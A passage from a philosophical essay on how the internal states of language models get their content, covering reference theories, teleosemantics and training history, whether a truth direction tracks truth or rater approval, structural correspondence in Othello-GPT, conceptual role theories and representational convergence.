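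Sometimes no input can separate two candidates for what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing these activations changed the network's predicted moves as expected. One state might represent that a square is black, or that the moves so far were ones that leave it black. Because the moves determine the board, every input that makes one of these true makes the other true as well. After such edits, however, the network also predicted suitable moves for boards that no legal game can reach. No legal list of moves corresponds to these boards, which supports the view that the state represents the board. But this is evidence about how the network uses the state,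 and on Dretske's and Fodor's theories, what a state represents depends only on what causes it.

### Words that inherit their reference

The words a model writes may refer for a simpler reason. According to a theory Kripke developed in the 1970s, a name gets its referent when someone first gives it to a person or thing, and speakers then pass the name on to others. If your use of the name "Richard Feynman" traces back to Feynman, you can refer to him even if you can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

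Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this theory to language models. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference comes from his belonging to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. A model's training text comes from that community too, so the model's lack of experience need not stop its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

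Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates the claim that a name refers because the speaker is thinking of something from the claim that the speaker must be able to identify it. Luke can't identify Peano but may still be thinking of him, so his ignorance shows less than it may seem to. It is much less clear that a model thinks of anyone.

Kripke also held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as before. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have not continued the chain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack such intentions and that their outputs are therefore meaningless. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention may be necessary, but warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who uses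 names successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that reference can survive without intentions. People use names automatically, so once they have learned a name, they keep its reference as long as they don't intend to use it differently. When they first learn it, something must connect their future use with past use. In people this is an intention, and in a model it is the design, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, by Green, calls this strategy needlessly controversial and points out that people don't seem to learn words from statistics over vectors. Koch seems right to reply, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that continuity of use is what matters, whatever mechanism produces it.

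*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a harder objection, that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. It argues that a model's words refer because its designers intended it to give true answers, not because it has joined a chain of speakers. The comparison with counting is not entirely fair, since someone who counts words does not go on to use them as the books did. But the two accounts differ mainly on why the words refer, and both trace their reference to people.

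Ambiguous words are more difficult for Koch. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this after mistaking a cricket bat in the window for the animal. She has said something false, even if everyone listening thinks she means the cricket bat, so her intention seems to determine which meaning "bat" has. The training text uses "bat" both ways, so designing a model to continue past use doesn't determine which meaning its word has. The surrounding text often does. Where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which kind of bat the model's sentence concerns, but this is far from showing that all its sentences are meaningless.

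Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that any string of letters could have meant something else, and that a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply, such as whether "boot" is British English for part of a car. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, offers a reasonable way to accept part of this. On Pepp's view, a model's words get meaning only from the language they belong to, whereas human words also get it from what their producers believe and intend. "Denver" in a model's answer can then refer to Denver even if the model intends nothing.

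### Why this does not settle what internal states represent

Nobody has ever used a direction in a model's activation space to talk about anything, so it can't inherit reference from earlier use, as words can. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a customer, Lucie, whose bank uses a network to assign her a credit score of 550. They suggest that the score is about credit risk because of the network's causal history, which includes training on scores that human assessors gave to earlier customers. Lucie then points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. Training matched only the network's final output to the assessors' scores, so the history that gives the final score its meaning does not directly give the neuron's output a meaning.

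The meaning of the words a model writes doesn't settle what the activation behind them represents. Adding the truth direction makes a model more likely to write "TRUE", which means true, but the direction may still represent something other than truth. Suppose a clerk stamps TRUE on every statement that appears in an official handbook. The stamp means that the statement is true, but the clerk only checks whether it is in the handbook. If the handbook is wrong, the stamp is false although the clerk's check was accurate. Similarly, a model's sentence about goldfish may be definitely false even though the activation that led to it correctly represents what most people believe.

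Working backwards is even less promising with ambiguous words. If a model writes "bat" and nothing in the text settles whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, we might look for an internal state that represents one or the other. But then the word's reference would depend on the state's content, so we could not use the word to establish that content.

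## Can training history fix what a state represents?

Causal theories have trouble explaining why a toad that snaps at a bee has made a mistake, since the bee causes the toad's brain state just as a fly does. *Teleosemantics*, a family of theories that the American philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop in the 1980s, instead explains what a state represents by what the state is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not one of their functions because the noise didn't help animals survive. A heart that stops still has its function but fails to perform it. On these theories, a state's history gives it the function of carrying information about something, and the state is in error when it occurs without that thing.

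Suppose that a frog has a state F like the toad's, and that F helped the frog's ancestors survive because it tended to occur when a fly was in reach. F then represents a fly. If a pellet flicked past the frog causes F, F still represents a fly, so the frog has made a mistake. F doesn't have to be right most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong, but its state can still represent a fox if the few correct alarms kept its ancestors alive.

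### Fly, food or speck?

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes step by step how a state like F helps a frog. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and triggers F through the retina. The frog's tongue hits the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and digesting it makes the frog a little more likely to live long enough to breed.

On the occasions that mattered in this history, the same object was a small dark moving thing, a fly and a meal. This makes it hard to say which of them F represents, a problem called *functional indeterminacy*. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right if F represents a small dark moving thing, but wrong if F represents a fly or food.

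History can distinguish some properties that always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small, and their colour makes no difference. The frog is a harder case because both of the fly's properties made a difference. Its size and movement set off F, and its food value kept the frog alive.

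Millikan starts from the parts of the frog that use F, which she calls the consumers of F. Shooting out the tongue helps the frog only if there is something nutritious to catch, so on her view F represents food, or an insect. Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that produces F, which evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things. The frog cannot detect nutrients at a distance, so on her view F represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that catches a pellet has represented it correctly even though it gets no food.

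Nicholas Shea's version, published in 2018, allows functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. If a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on because this gets it food, its internal states can acquire new functions within its lifetime. To find a state's content, Shea asks which of its relations to the world best explains how the system achieved the results that evolution or learning reinforced. This seems to favour the view that the frog's state represents the fly rather than the fly's image on the retina, because only the fly feeds the frog. Shea's version is the most relevant to neural networks, because they learn but do not reproduce.

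None of these answers is generally accepted. Millikan's consumers also need the fly to be non-poisonous and light enough for the tongue, and it is hard to say why F represents food but not these other conditions. On Neander's view, a frog that fills its stomach with lead pellets has made no perceptual mistake, which many people find hard to accept. Neander also has to explain why F represents the speck and not the retinal image through which the frog detects it, so the distance problem returns. People also disagree about what F represents, so there is no agreed answer against which to judge a theory.

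### Bergman's case for living with it

Bergman suggests that F may have several contents. A theory that allows this can still rule some contents out. For example, F doesn't represent the date of a battle, because no frog ever benefited from F because of such a date. Bergman calls the set of contents that remain the state's *indeterminacy profile*, and proposes two tests for whether a theory with such profiles is acceptable.

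Content usually sets a standard that the state can fail to meet, helps us make sense of the behaviour that the state produces, and identifies what the state is evidence of. The test of *theoretical adequacy* is whether it can still do all three. The frog's profile passes. A pellet meets the standard for "speck" but not the standard for "insect", so F is right in one respect and wrong in another. F is better evidence of a speck than of an insect, but the frog's behaviour makes more sense if there is an insect, so someone who knows both contents knows more than someone who knows only one. A profile containing "there is an insect" and "there is no insect" would fail the test, because F can't be evidence of both.

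A theory is *extensionally adequate* if it fits the contents that people actually attribute. This theory fits quite well for F, because experts disagree about F and the theory allows that each of them has noticed part of the truth. Beliefs are a harder case, because nearly everyone thinks that the belief that snow is white has exactly that content, and a theory that gave it five contents would have a serious problem. Bergman expects teleosemantics to give beliefs definite contents, but leaves defending this to later work.

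Bergman earlier defended this sort of indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness, but now thinks the comparison probably fails. The word "tall" does not have a set of exact meanings, such as "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm", in the way that F has the contents "speck" and "insect". The case for tolerating indeterminacy therefore depends more on the two tests.

A direction in a language model's activation space seems closer to F than to a belief, since there is no settled practice for saying what it represents. On Bergman's approach, the direction could therefore represent both that a statement is true and that a rater would approve it. A high reading for the unsafe code that every rater approved would then be right about approval and wrong about truth. That may be a complete description of the case, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to know which standard the reading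 should meet.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Networks have a history of training rather than of evolution. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight *w* by a rule of the form

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the network did on some examples, and η sets the size of the step. The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. The rule therefore moves every weight in the direction that should reduce the loss.

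Training differs from natural selection in several ways. There is usually one network rather than a population, it has no offspring, and the algorithm calculates which changes would help without trying out rival versions. If functions require competition between reproducing variants, training doesn't create them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that on some leading theories, including Shea's, learning is enough to create functions. They seem to be right that the difference doesn't matter much here. Hearts have a function because their effects explain why animals still have them, and a trained weight similarly has its value because of its effects on the loss.

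This gives teleosemantics an advantage over causal abstraction. If a unit connects to nothing later in the network, changing it does not change the loss, so the gradient for any weight leading into it is zero. Nothing the unit does affects how training adjusts those weights. A parasite feature that depends on such a unit may pass an interchange test, but it has no function and so represents nothing. The training rule is less helpful for parts that do affect the loss, because it adjusts billions of weights at once and many states contribute to each success. It may be very hard to establish which of a direction's effects explains why it persisted through training.

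### Does predicting words give a model functions about the world?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, could represent words but not the things they stand for. Its developers trained it to continue text in a probable way, which required only information about text. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without being given any examples. But to say that Richard I was king of England before John, it only had to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin preferred this explanation partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions as well.

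People also used GPT-3 to answer questions, but Butlin did not think this changed what its states represented. Someone can use a shoe to hammer in a nail, but hammering doesn't explain why the shoe has its shape. Butlin was more optimistic about a medical chatbot that developers build to diagnose patients. Its success would depend on whether the patient really has a rash, so it could have states whose function is to carry information about rashes.

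Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, but argue that it can acquire further functions that it performs by predicting tokens. According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The model gets the information from texts written by people who deal with the world. They argue that post-training is the clearest source of the selection history.

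Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. States that help the model answer accurately will tend to survive this process because of the information they carry about the world. The model may still give many inaccurate answers, and these are errors because training has given it the function of answering accurately.

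Post-training changes the weights, so its goals are more than a use that people find for a finished model. Butlin's own account of the medical chatbot seems to allow for these goals, so the two sides disagree mainly about pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can give a model functions about the world in narrow domains such as Othello, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move. Othello-GPT supports this, because a model that had only memorized common move sequences should not have produced suitable moves for boards that no legal game can reach. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the inference that a model trained to predict words cannot represent the world.

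The frog's problem recurs when a model learns from ordinary text rather than Othello moves. The toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* develops a truth direction because distinguishing true first claims from false ones helps it predict a text's second claim. The part of the network that uses the direction does its job well when the text is reliable, so on Millikan's approach the direction seems to represent *this text is reliable*. The part that produces the direction compares the first claim with what the network has stored from other texts, so on Neander's approach the direction seems to represent *this claim matches what texts usually say*. Claims that match what texts usually say are true in the toy model's data, but often aren't on the internet.

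Grindrod (2024) objects to relying so heavily on post-training, because pre-trained models are already impressive and it would be odd if a fairly minor adjustment determined whether their states are about the world. Grindrod prefers to apply Millikan's theory to the words that models produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since very simple animals have states with content. That is a good reply, but post-training often works on existing states. Feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly, and biologists can say that feathers gained a new function when flight began to explain why they persisted. The content of a truth direction might likewise change from something about texts to something about the world, while the direction itself stays almost the same in activation space.

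The theory also implies, surprisingly, that processing images or controlling a robot may not give a model's states new functions. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, succeeds whenever it finds the right pair, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states any function beyond matching. Connecting a language model to a robot's body would add functions only if the robot's successes and failures changed the model's weights, as they do in some newer systems.

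### True, or approved by raters?

Even if post-training gives a model functions that concern more than text, those functions may not concern truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward what people *believe*. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example assumes raters who always prefer the more accurate answer, but real raters make mistakes, and the training algorithm gets information about the facts only through them. The most common method uses even their judgments only indirectly. A separate network, the reward model, is trained to predict which answers raters will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

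A frog that catches a pellet goes hungry, so the history of frogs contains a penalty for being fooled. But a model gets the same reward for an answer the rater approves whether it is true or false, and nothing for a true answer the rater rejects. Approval therefore works like size in Sober's toy, which sorts balls by size. Truth isn't quite like the balls' colour, because raters often approve an answer *because* it is true, but it affects the reward only through their approval.

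More data from the same raters can't favour truth over approval, because the two go together where the raters are right, and the data favour approval where the raters are wrong. To get data that favour truth, developers need labels from another source on questions that the raters would get wrong. They can get these labels by running software, putting a proof through a proof checker, or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

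Suppose that each training statement has one label, either from a rater or from a reliable check. Let *n* be the number of statements that a rater has labelled wrongly, and let *m* be the number that a check has labelled correctly and a rater would have labelled wrongly. A state that follows truth perfectly disagrees with *n* labels, and a state that follows approval perfectly disagrees with *m*. Truth therefore fits the labels better only if

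$$m > n$$

If raters would be wrong about 200 statements out of 10,000, and developers choose at random which statements to check, they will have to check about half of the 10,000 before truth fits the labels as well as approval does. They could do much better by concentrating on the kinds of question that raters find hard. But a state that tracks truth where checks are likely and approval everywhere else would fit every label. This alternative is plausible, unlike quus, because a model can easily distinguish a programming task from a question about history. Checks also introduce new alternatives. For example, a state could represent whether software passes its tests rather than whether it is correct, since software can pass all its tests and still have a flaw.

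Cappelen and Dever's credit-scoring network, which learned to match human assessors, has the same problem. If the assessors underrated people from a certain district, training rewarded the network for doing so too. Its training history then favours "an assessor would give this person a low score" over "this person is a bad risk". Records of who repaid their loans would distinguish the two, at least for people who got loans.

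A defender of the truth reading could say that the raters were told to reward accuracy, so an approved falsehood is a fault in the training process. But this argument relies on what the developers intended as well as on what training rewarded. The defender could also point out that developers select between whole models. If they discard versions that give false answers, truth helps to explain which models they keep. This is a real selection process, and it can penalise errors that the raters missed. But it compares far fewer candidates than gradient descent does, so it is probably weak evidence about the function of any one direction.

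*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes relying on people's purposes instead of training history. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever its developers trained it on. Each component's function is whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer those questions, even if nobody knows what that is. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater partly because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. Forming these plates can be the minerals' function even though no Roman knew about it.

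This proposal suits researchers, who usually want to know how a model does its present job, not how it came to exist. But it doesn't clearly favour truth as the content either. On this proposal, the clerk who stamps statements TRUE seems to have the function of checking the handbook, even if the office's purpose is to certify truths. A truth direction could likewise help a chatbot answer factual questions by carrying information about what people believe. The proposal also implies that a state's content can change when a customer finds a new use for the model, even if the model stays the same.

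### Swampman and copied weights

The best-known objection to basing content on history comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a man. "Swampman" walks and talks as the man would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection or learning, his brain states represent nothing, although they work just as the man's do.

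The machine version is a model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained chatbot. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, this is as likely as correctly predicting 128 billion coin tosses in a row, but if it happened, every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained model's states would not represent anything in the world, because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

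This view has some merit. A stone that a river has worn into the shape of an axe may cut as well as an axe, but a blunt patch on its edge isn't a defect, because the stone has no purpose. Still, someone who found the two models on unlabelled drives could use them in the same ways and explain their answers in the same terms. If only one has states with content, that doesn't affect what either model will do.

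Landau and Keren describe Shea's reply that Swampman lacks settled content only at the start. As he deals with his surroundings and learns from the results, his states acquire functions. A deployed model with fixed weights does not learn this way, so it could lack content indefinitely. A short period of further training, however, would start giving it functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that examples in a prompt can also give a model a temporary function, because the model adapts to them within a single run. If so, the chance-made model might acquire content for the length of a conversation.

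They also consider a model that was only pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that was also post-trained. Their view implies that the first model's states have only the contents that pre-training can provide. The same direction could then represent truth in one model and something about texts in the other.

Ordinary copying doesn't raise this problem. When a company runs a chatbot on thousands of machines, each copy has its weights because of what those weights did during training, much as a frog has its eyes because of what its ancestors' eyes did. The copies therefore inherit their functions. The chance-made model has the same weights, but not because of anything they did during training.

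*Merged* models are less clear. Developers sometimes average the weights of two models that they trained separately:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)$$

Each parent model has a history of selection, but training never rewarded this combination of the two, and a direction that worked in both parents may work differently in the merged model. An animal also combines genes from two parents, but evolution has tested those genes in many earlier combinations. If a direction does the same thing in the merged model as it did in both parents, it seems reasonable to say that it keeps its function. A direction that does something new has no function until somebody tests the merged model and keeps it because of what that direction does.

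In *distillation*, developers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it cannot inherit functions as a copy does. Its training rewards it for matching the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. Suppose the developers trained the teacher with enough independent checks for one of its directions to represent truth. A copy of the teacher would have such a direction too, but a student that gave the same answers might have one that represents only *the teacher would accept this*, unless its developers also trained it on cases that the teacher gets wrong.

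## Can internal structure fix what a state represents?

If content depends on training history, two models with identical weights can represent different things. An alternative is to look for content in how a system's states relate to one another. On a map of France, the dot for Lyon sits between the dots for Paris and Marseille, roughly as Lyon lies between those cities. Someone who knew the country could work out which dot was which from the pattern alone. Theories of *structural representation* hold that internal states represent things at least partly because the relations among the states match the relations among those things.

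A set of states corresponds structurally to a domain if we can pair the states with things in the domain so that a relation among the states mirrors a relation among the things. The two relations can differ in kind. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other. Excitation among the cells therefore mirrors adjacency among the places.

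### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman's objection was that structure is too easy to find. Suppose that a relation *R* holds between some of a network's states, and let *f* pair each state with a different teaspoon. Now define a relation *S* on the teaspoons:

$$S = \{(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) \in R\}$$

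Suppose each of a network's states is paired with a different teaspoon, and *R* is a relation between states. We can define a relation *S* that holds between two teaspoons exactly when *R* holds between their paired states, so the states correspond structurally to the teaspoons. The same method works for any domain with enough members. If structural correspondence were enough for representation, a network's states would therefore represent every such domain.

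One can reply that *S* is an artificial relation and that only real ones, such as distance or similarity, should count. This is Lewis's appeal to naturalness again, and it deals with the teaspoon example. But it doesn't help if the domain is symmetrical. Suppose a system has four states in a ring, with state 1 close to states 2 and 4, state 2 close to states 1 and 3, and so on. The four points of the compass also form a ring, since each is a quarter turn from two others. Of the 24 ways to pair the states with the points, 8 preserve the ring, because state 1 can go with any of the four points, state 2 must go with one of that point's two neighbours, and the other two pairings are then fixed. State 1 might be north and state 2 east, or state 1 west and state 2 south, and the ring structure gives no reason to prefer either pairing.

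An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, fits this case closely. The researchers gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. When the examples in the prompt covered only north and east, GPT-3 also got south and west right, as one would expect if matching two neighbouring directions to words determines the other matches. It also answered correctly when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. GPT-3 had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, and it used the examples to pick one of the possible ways of matching words to directions.

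Richer structures have fewer symmetries. If four roads of different lengths joined four towns in a ring, and the distances between the states matched those lengths, only one pairing of states with towns would preserve the structure. English has some of this extra structure, because people associate north with cold and east with the sunrise. But these associations help to settle what "north" stands for only if something has settled what "cold" stands for. And even a unique pairing with one domain doesn't exclude other domains. Four other towns could have roads of the same lengths, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone wouldn't settle which of these domains the states represent.

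### Exploited correspondence

Most defenders of structural theories therefore add that the system must *exploit* the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states. Slight differences in colour among neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the correspondence holds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, how well they match the asteroids makes no difference to whether the frog catches a fly.

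This repair can also break a symmetry. Suppose that a robot uses the four states in the ring to steer. All eight pairings preserve the structure, but only one of them explains why the robot reaches its destination. However, we now need to know what counts as success. Williams, like Shea, takes this from the history that stabilised the system's behaviour, so the theory no longer avoids the problem of two identical models with different histories. Structure narrows down the candidates, but history or purpose is still needed to help choose among them.

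### The Othello networks

Othello is a good place to look for an exploited correspondence because researchers know the domain completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens such as "C5", and the data didn't indicate that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were adjacent.

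After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The probes that read the board with an error rate of 1.7% were small non-linear networks. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time, which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced these errors to the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes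 for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so both describe the same information. But the network's processing fits "mine" and "yours" better. For instance, some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves. Here, examining the mechanism gave a good reason to prefer one content over a close alternative.

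To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and let the network finish its computation. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. They tried 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Nanda and colleagues later did the same with ordinary boards using a simpler method, adding a probe's direction to the activations at each layer, and could also erase a disc.

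| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc on a possible board | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc on an impossible board | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The network's processing is clearly sensitive to these states, and its success at choosing legal moves depends on how well they match the board. This is strong evidence that the network exploits the correspondence.

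But the network does not seem to compute the board by one general method. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that earlier research had identified. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers one small part of the board and is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. A later layer helps to find the legal moves once the network has worked out the board. Singh and colleagues could describe 913 of its 2,048 neurons fairly accurately with short rules about particular squares. Nanda and colleagues also found that towards the end of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it must sometimes have another way of finding them.

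The network could still represent the board while using these local rules, just as a player who keeps track of a game with a collection of tricks can know where the discs are. Some of the rules help the network work out what is on each square, and others use the result to find legal moves. The states that the probes read match the board and influence the network's moves.

It would be more serious if a network treated the same board differently depending on how the game had reached it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking single moves can miss this. If players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether a model allows the same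 continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different ones after sequences that lead to different states. A model that they trained on taxi routes in Manhattan almost always gave a valid next turn, and its activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the street map that best fitted its behaviour contained impossible streets, and its route planning broke down when they introduced detours.

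Othello networks differ on this test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, whereas the network trained on random games does not have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that the random-game network gives illegal moves little total probability, though the figure rises to about 7% near the end of a game. The championship network's states correspond only roughly to the board, so we have less reason to say that they represent it. Training on 20 million random games seems to have produced something much closer to a real map of the board.

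Even that map has a small symmetry. Othello's starting position looks the same if you rotate the board 180 degrees or reflect it across either long diagonal, and each of these changes turns every legal game into another legal game. Including the unchanged board, four ways of pairing the tokens with squares fit the rules equally well. "C5" stands for C5 rather than F4, the opposite square, only because of the notation people use.

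### A language model's map of the world

Language models also have states that mirror things outside them. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that similarities between the activations for colour words in text-only models modestly but significantly match the similarities between the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations for places and events follow where the places are on the globe and when the events happened.

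But the text has a structure too. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words also mirror the colours. A model might use only its match with these statistics, and its match with the colours would then be a side effect. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier illustrated this kind of worry with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable. It learns which signals follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the people on the line. It may answer a message about coconuts convincingly, but it has never come across a coconut and seems unable to connect the signal with one.

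Williams accepts that a text-only model cannot succeed or fail by acting on a coconut, but argues that its success might still depend on facts about the world. Some evidence supports the first condition, sensitivity to relations. Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the model was about to name another country often produced that country's capital, such as "Beijing" for China, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model therefore seems to use at least some of the relations between its vectors.

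Whether the second condition holds depends on how we describe the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would give the wrong capital but correctly predict what people write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, decides between these standards by looking at training, and holds that post-training can make accuracy part of the task.

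Even a model whose only task is to predict text might use real geography as a step in its calculations, so Williams proposes a test. People often associate Australia with Sydney rather than Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos rather than Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the associations in the text, and see which change helps more. They should check whether a model without post-training predicts text better, and whether a post-trained model answers more accurately.

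Nobody seems to have run the full test. Chen and colleagues came close when they pushed two models' activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates and found that the models got worse at naming the right country. But Williams points out that accuracy was the wrong measure, because both models had been trained only to predict text. Williams also points out that Chen and colleagues did not compare geography with the statistics of the text. For a post-trained model, raters' beliefs about capitals would be a natural third structure to add.

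### Meaning as a role among other states

Some philosophers would say that looking for a link to coconuts is a mistake, because a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences. Ned Block developed this kind of theory, called a *conceptual role* theory, in the 1980s. Part of what makes a state mean "north", for example, is that it leads to "not south". Millière and Buckner describe how Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. Piantadosi and Hill pointed out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so its meaning can't come from a connection to one. Text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate, and a model can learn these relations from text alone.

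Internal structure can help distinguish a direction that represents truth from one that represents what most people believe, which causes and training history could not do. If two statements are true, the statement joining them with "and" must also be true. But if 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both. A direction that gave high readings to two claims and a low one to their combination would therefore be behaving more like majority belief than truth, and researchers could check for this across many pairs of statements.

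The check would not settle the matter, though, because the claims that follow from a consistent but mistaken textbook also obey the rule for "and". A direction that represented falsehood would follow the same rule for "and" that a direction representing truth follows for "or", so the pattern separates truth from falsehood only if we already know which word means "and".

This is one case of a general objection that a state's role among other states does not supply its truth conditions. Inferences connect sentences with other sentences, so we could permute what all the words refer to without changing any inference. Block himself wondered whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only one of the things that determine it. His original theory also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. Millière and Buckner add that statistical links between words may only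 imitate inferential roles.

The other main objection is *holism*. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one connection may change every meaning in the network. When someone learns that Pluto is not a planet, the role of "planet" changes, and so do the roles of "Neptune", "orbit" and anything else connected to it. No two people would then mean the same thing by any word, and the content of a model's states would change with every step of training. A defender can say that only some connections matter, but must then explain which ones. Or she can require only that meanings be similar, and researchers have tried to measure such similarity between models.

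### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They suggested that as models get larger and better, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model processes pictures and another processes text, because all of them are approximating the same underlying reality. To compare two models, researchers can show both the same inputs and calculate how similar each pair of inputs looks to each model:

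$$K_f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is a model's activation for the input *x*. Two models are aligned if pairs of inputs that get high values from one tend to get high values from the other. For pictures and text, one model takes the picture as input and the other takes its caption. Rotating a model's whole activation space doesn't change these values, so the comparison depends only on structure.

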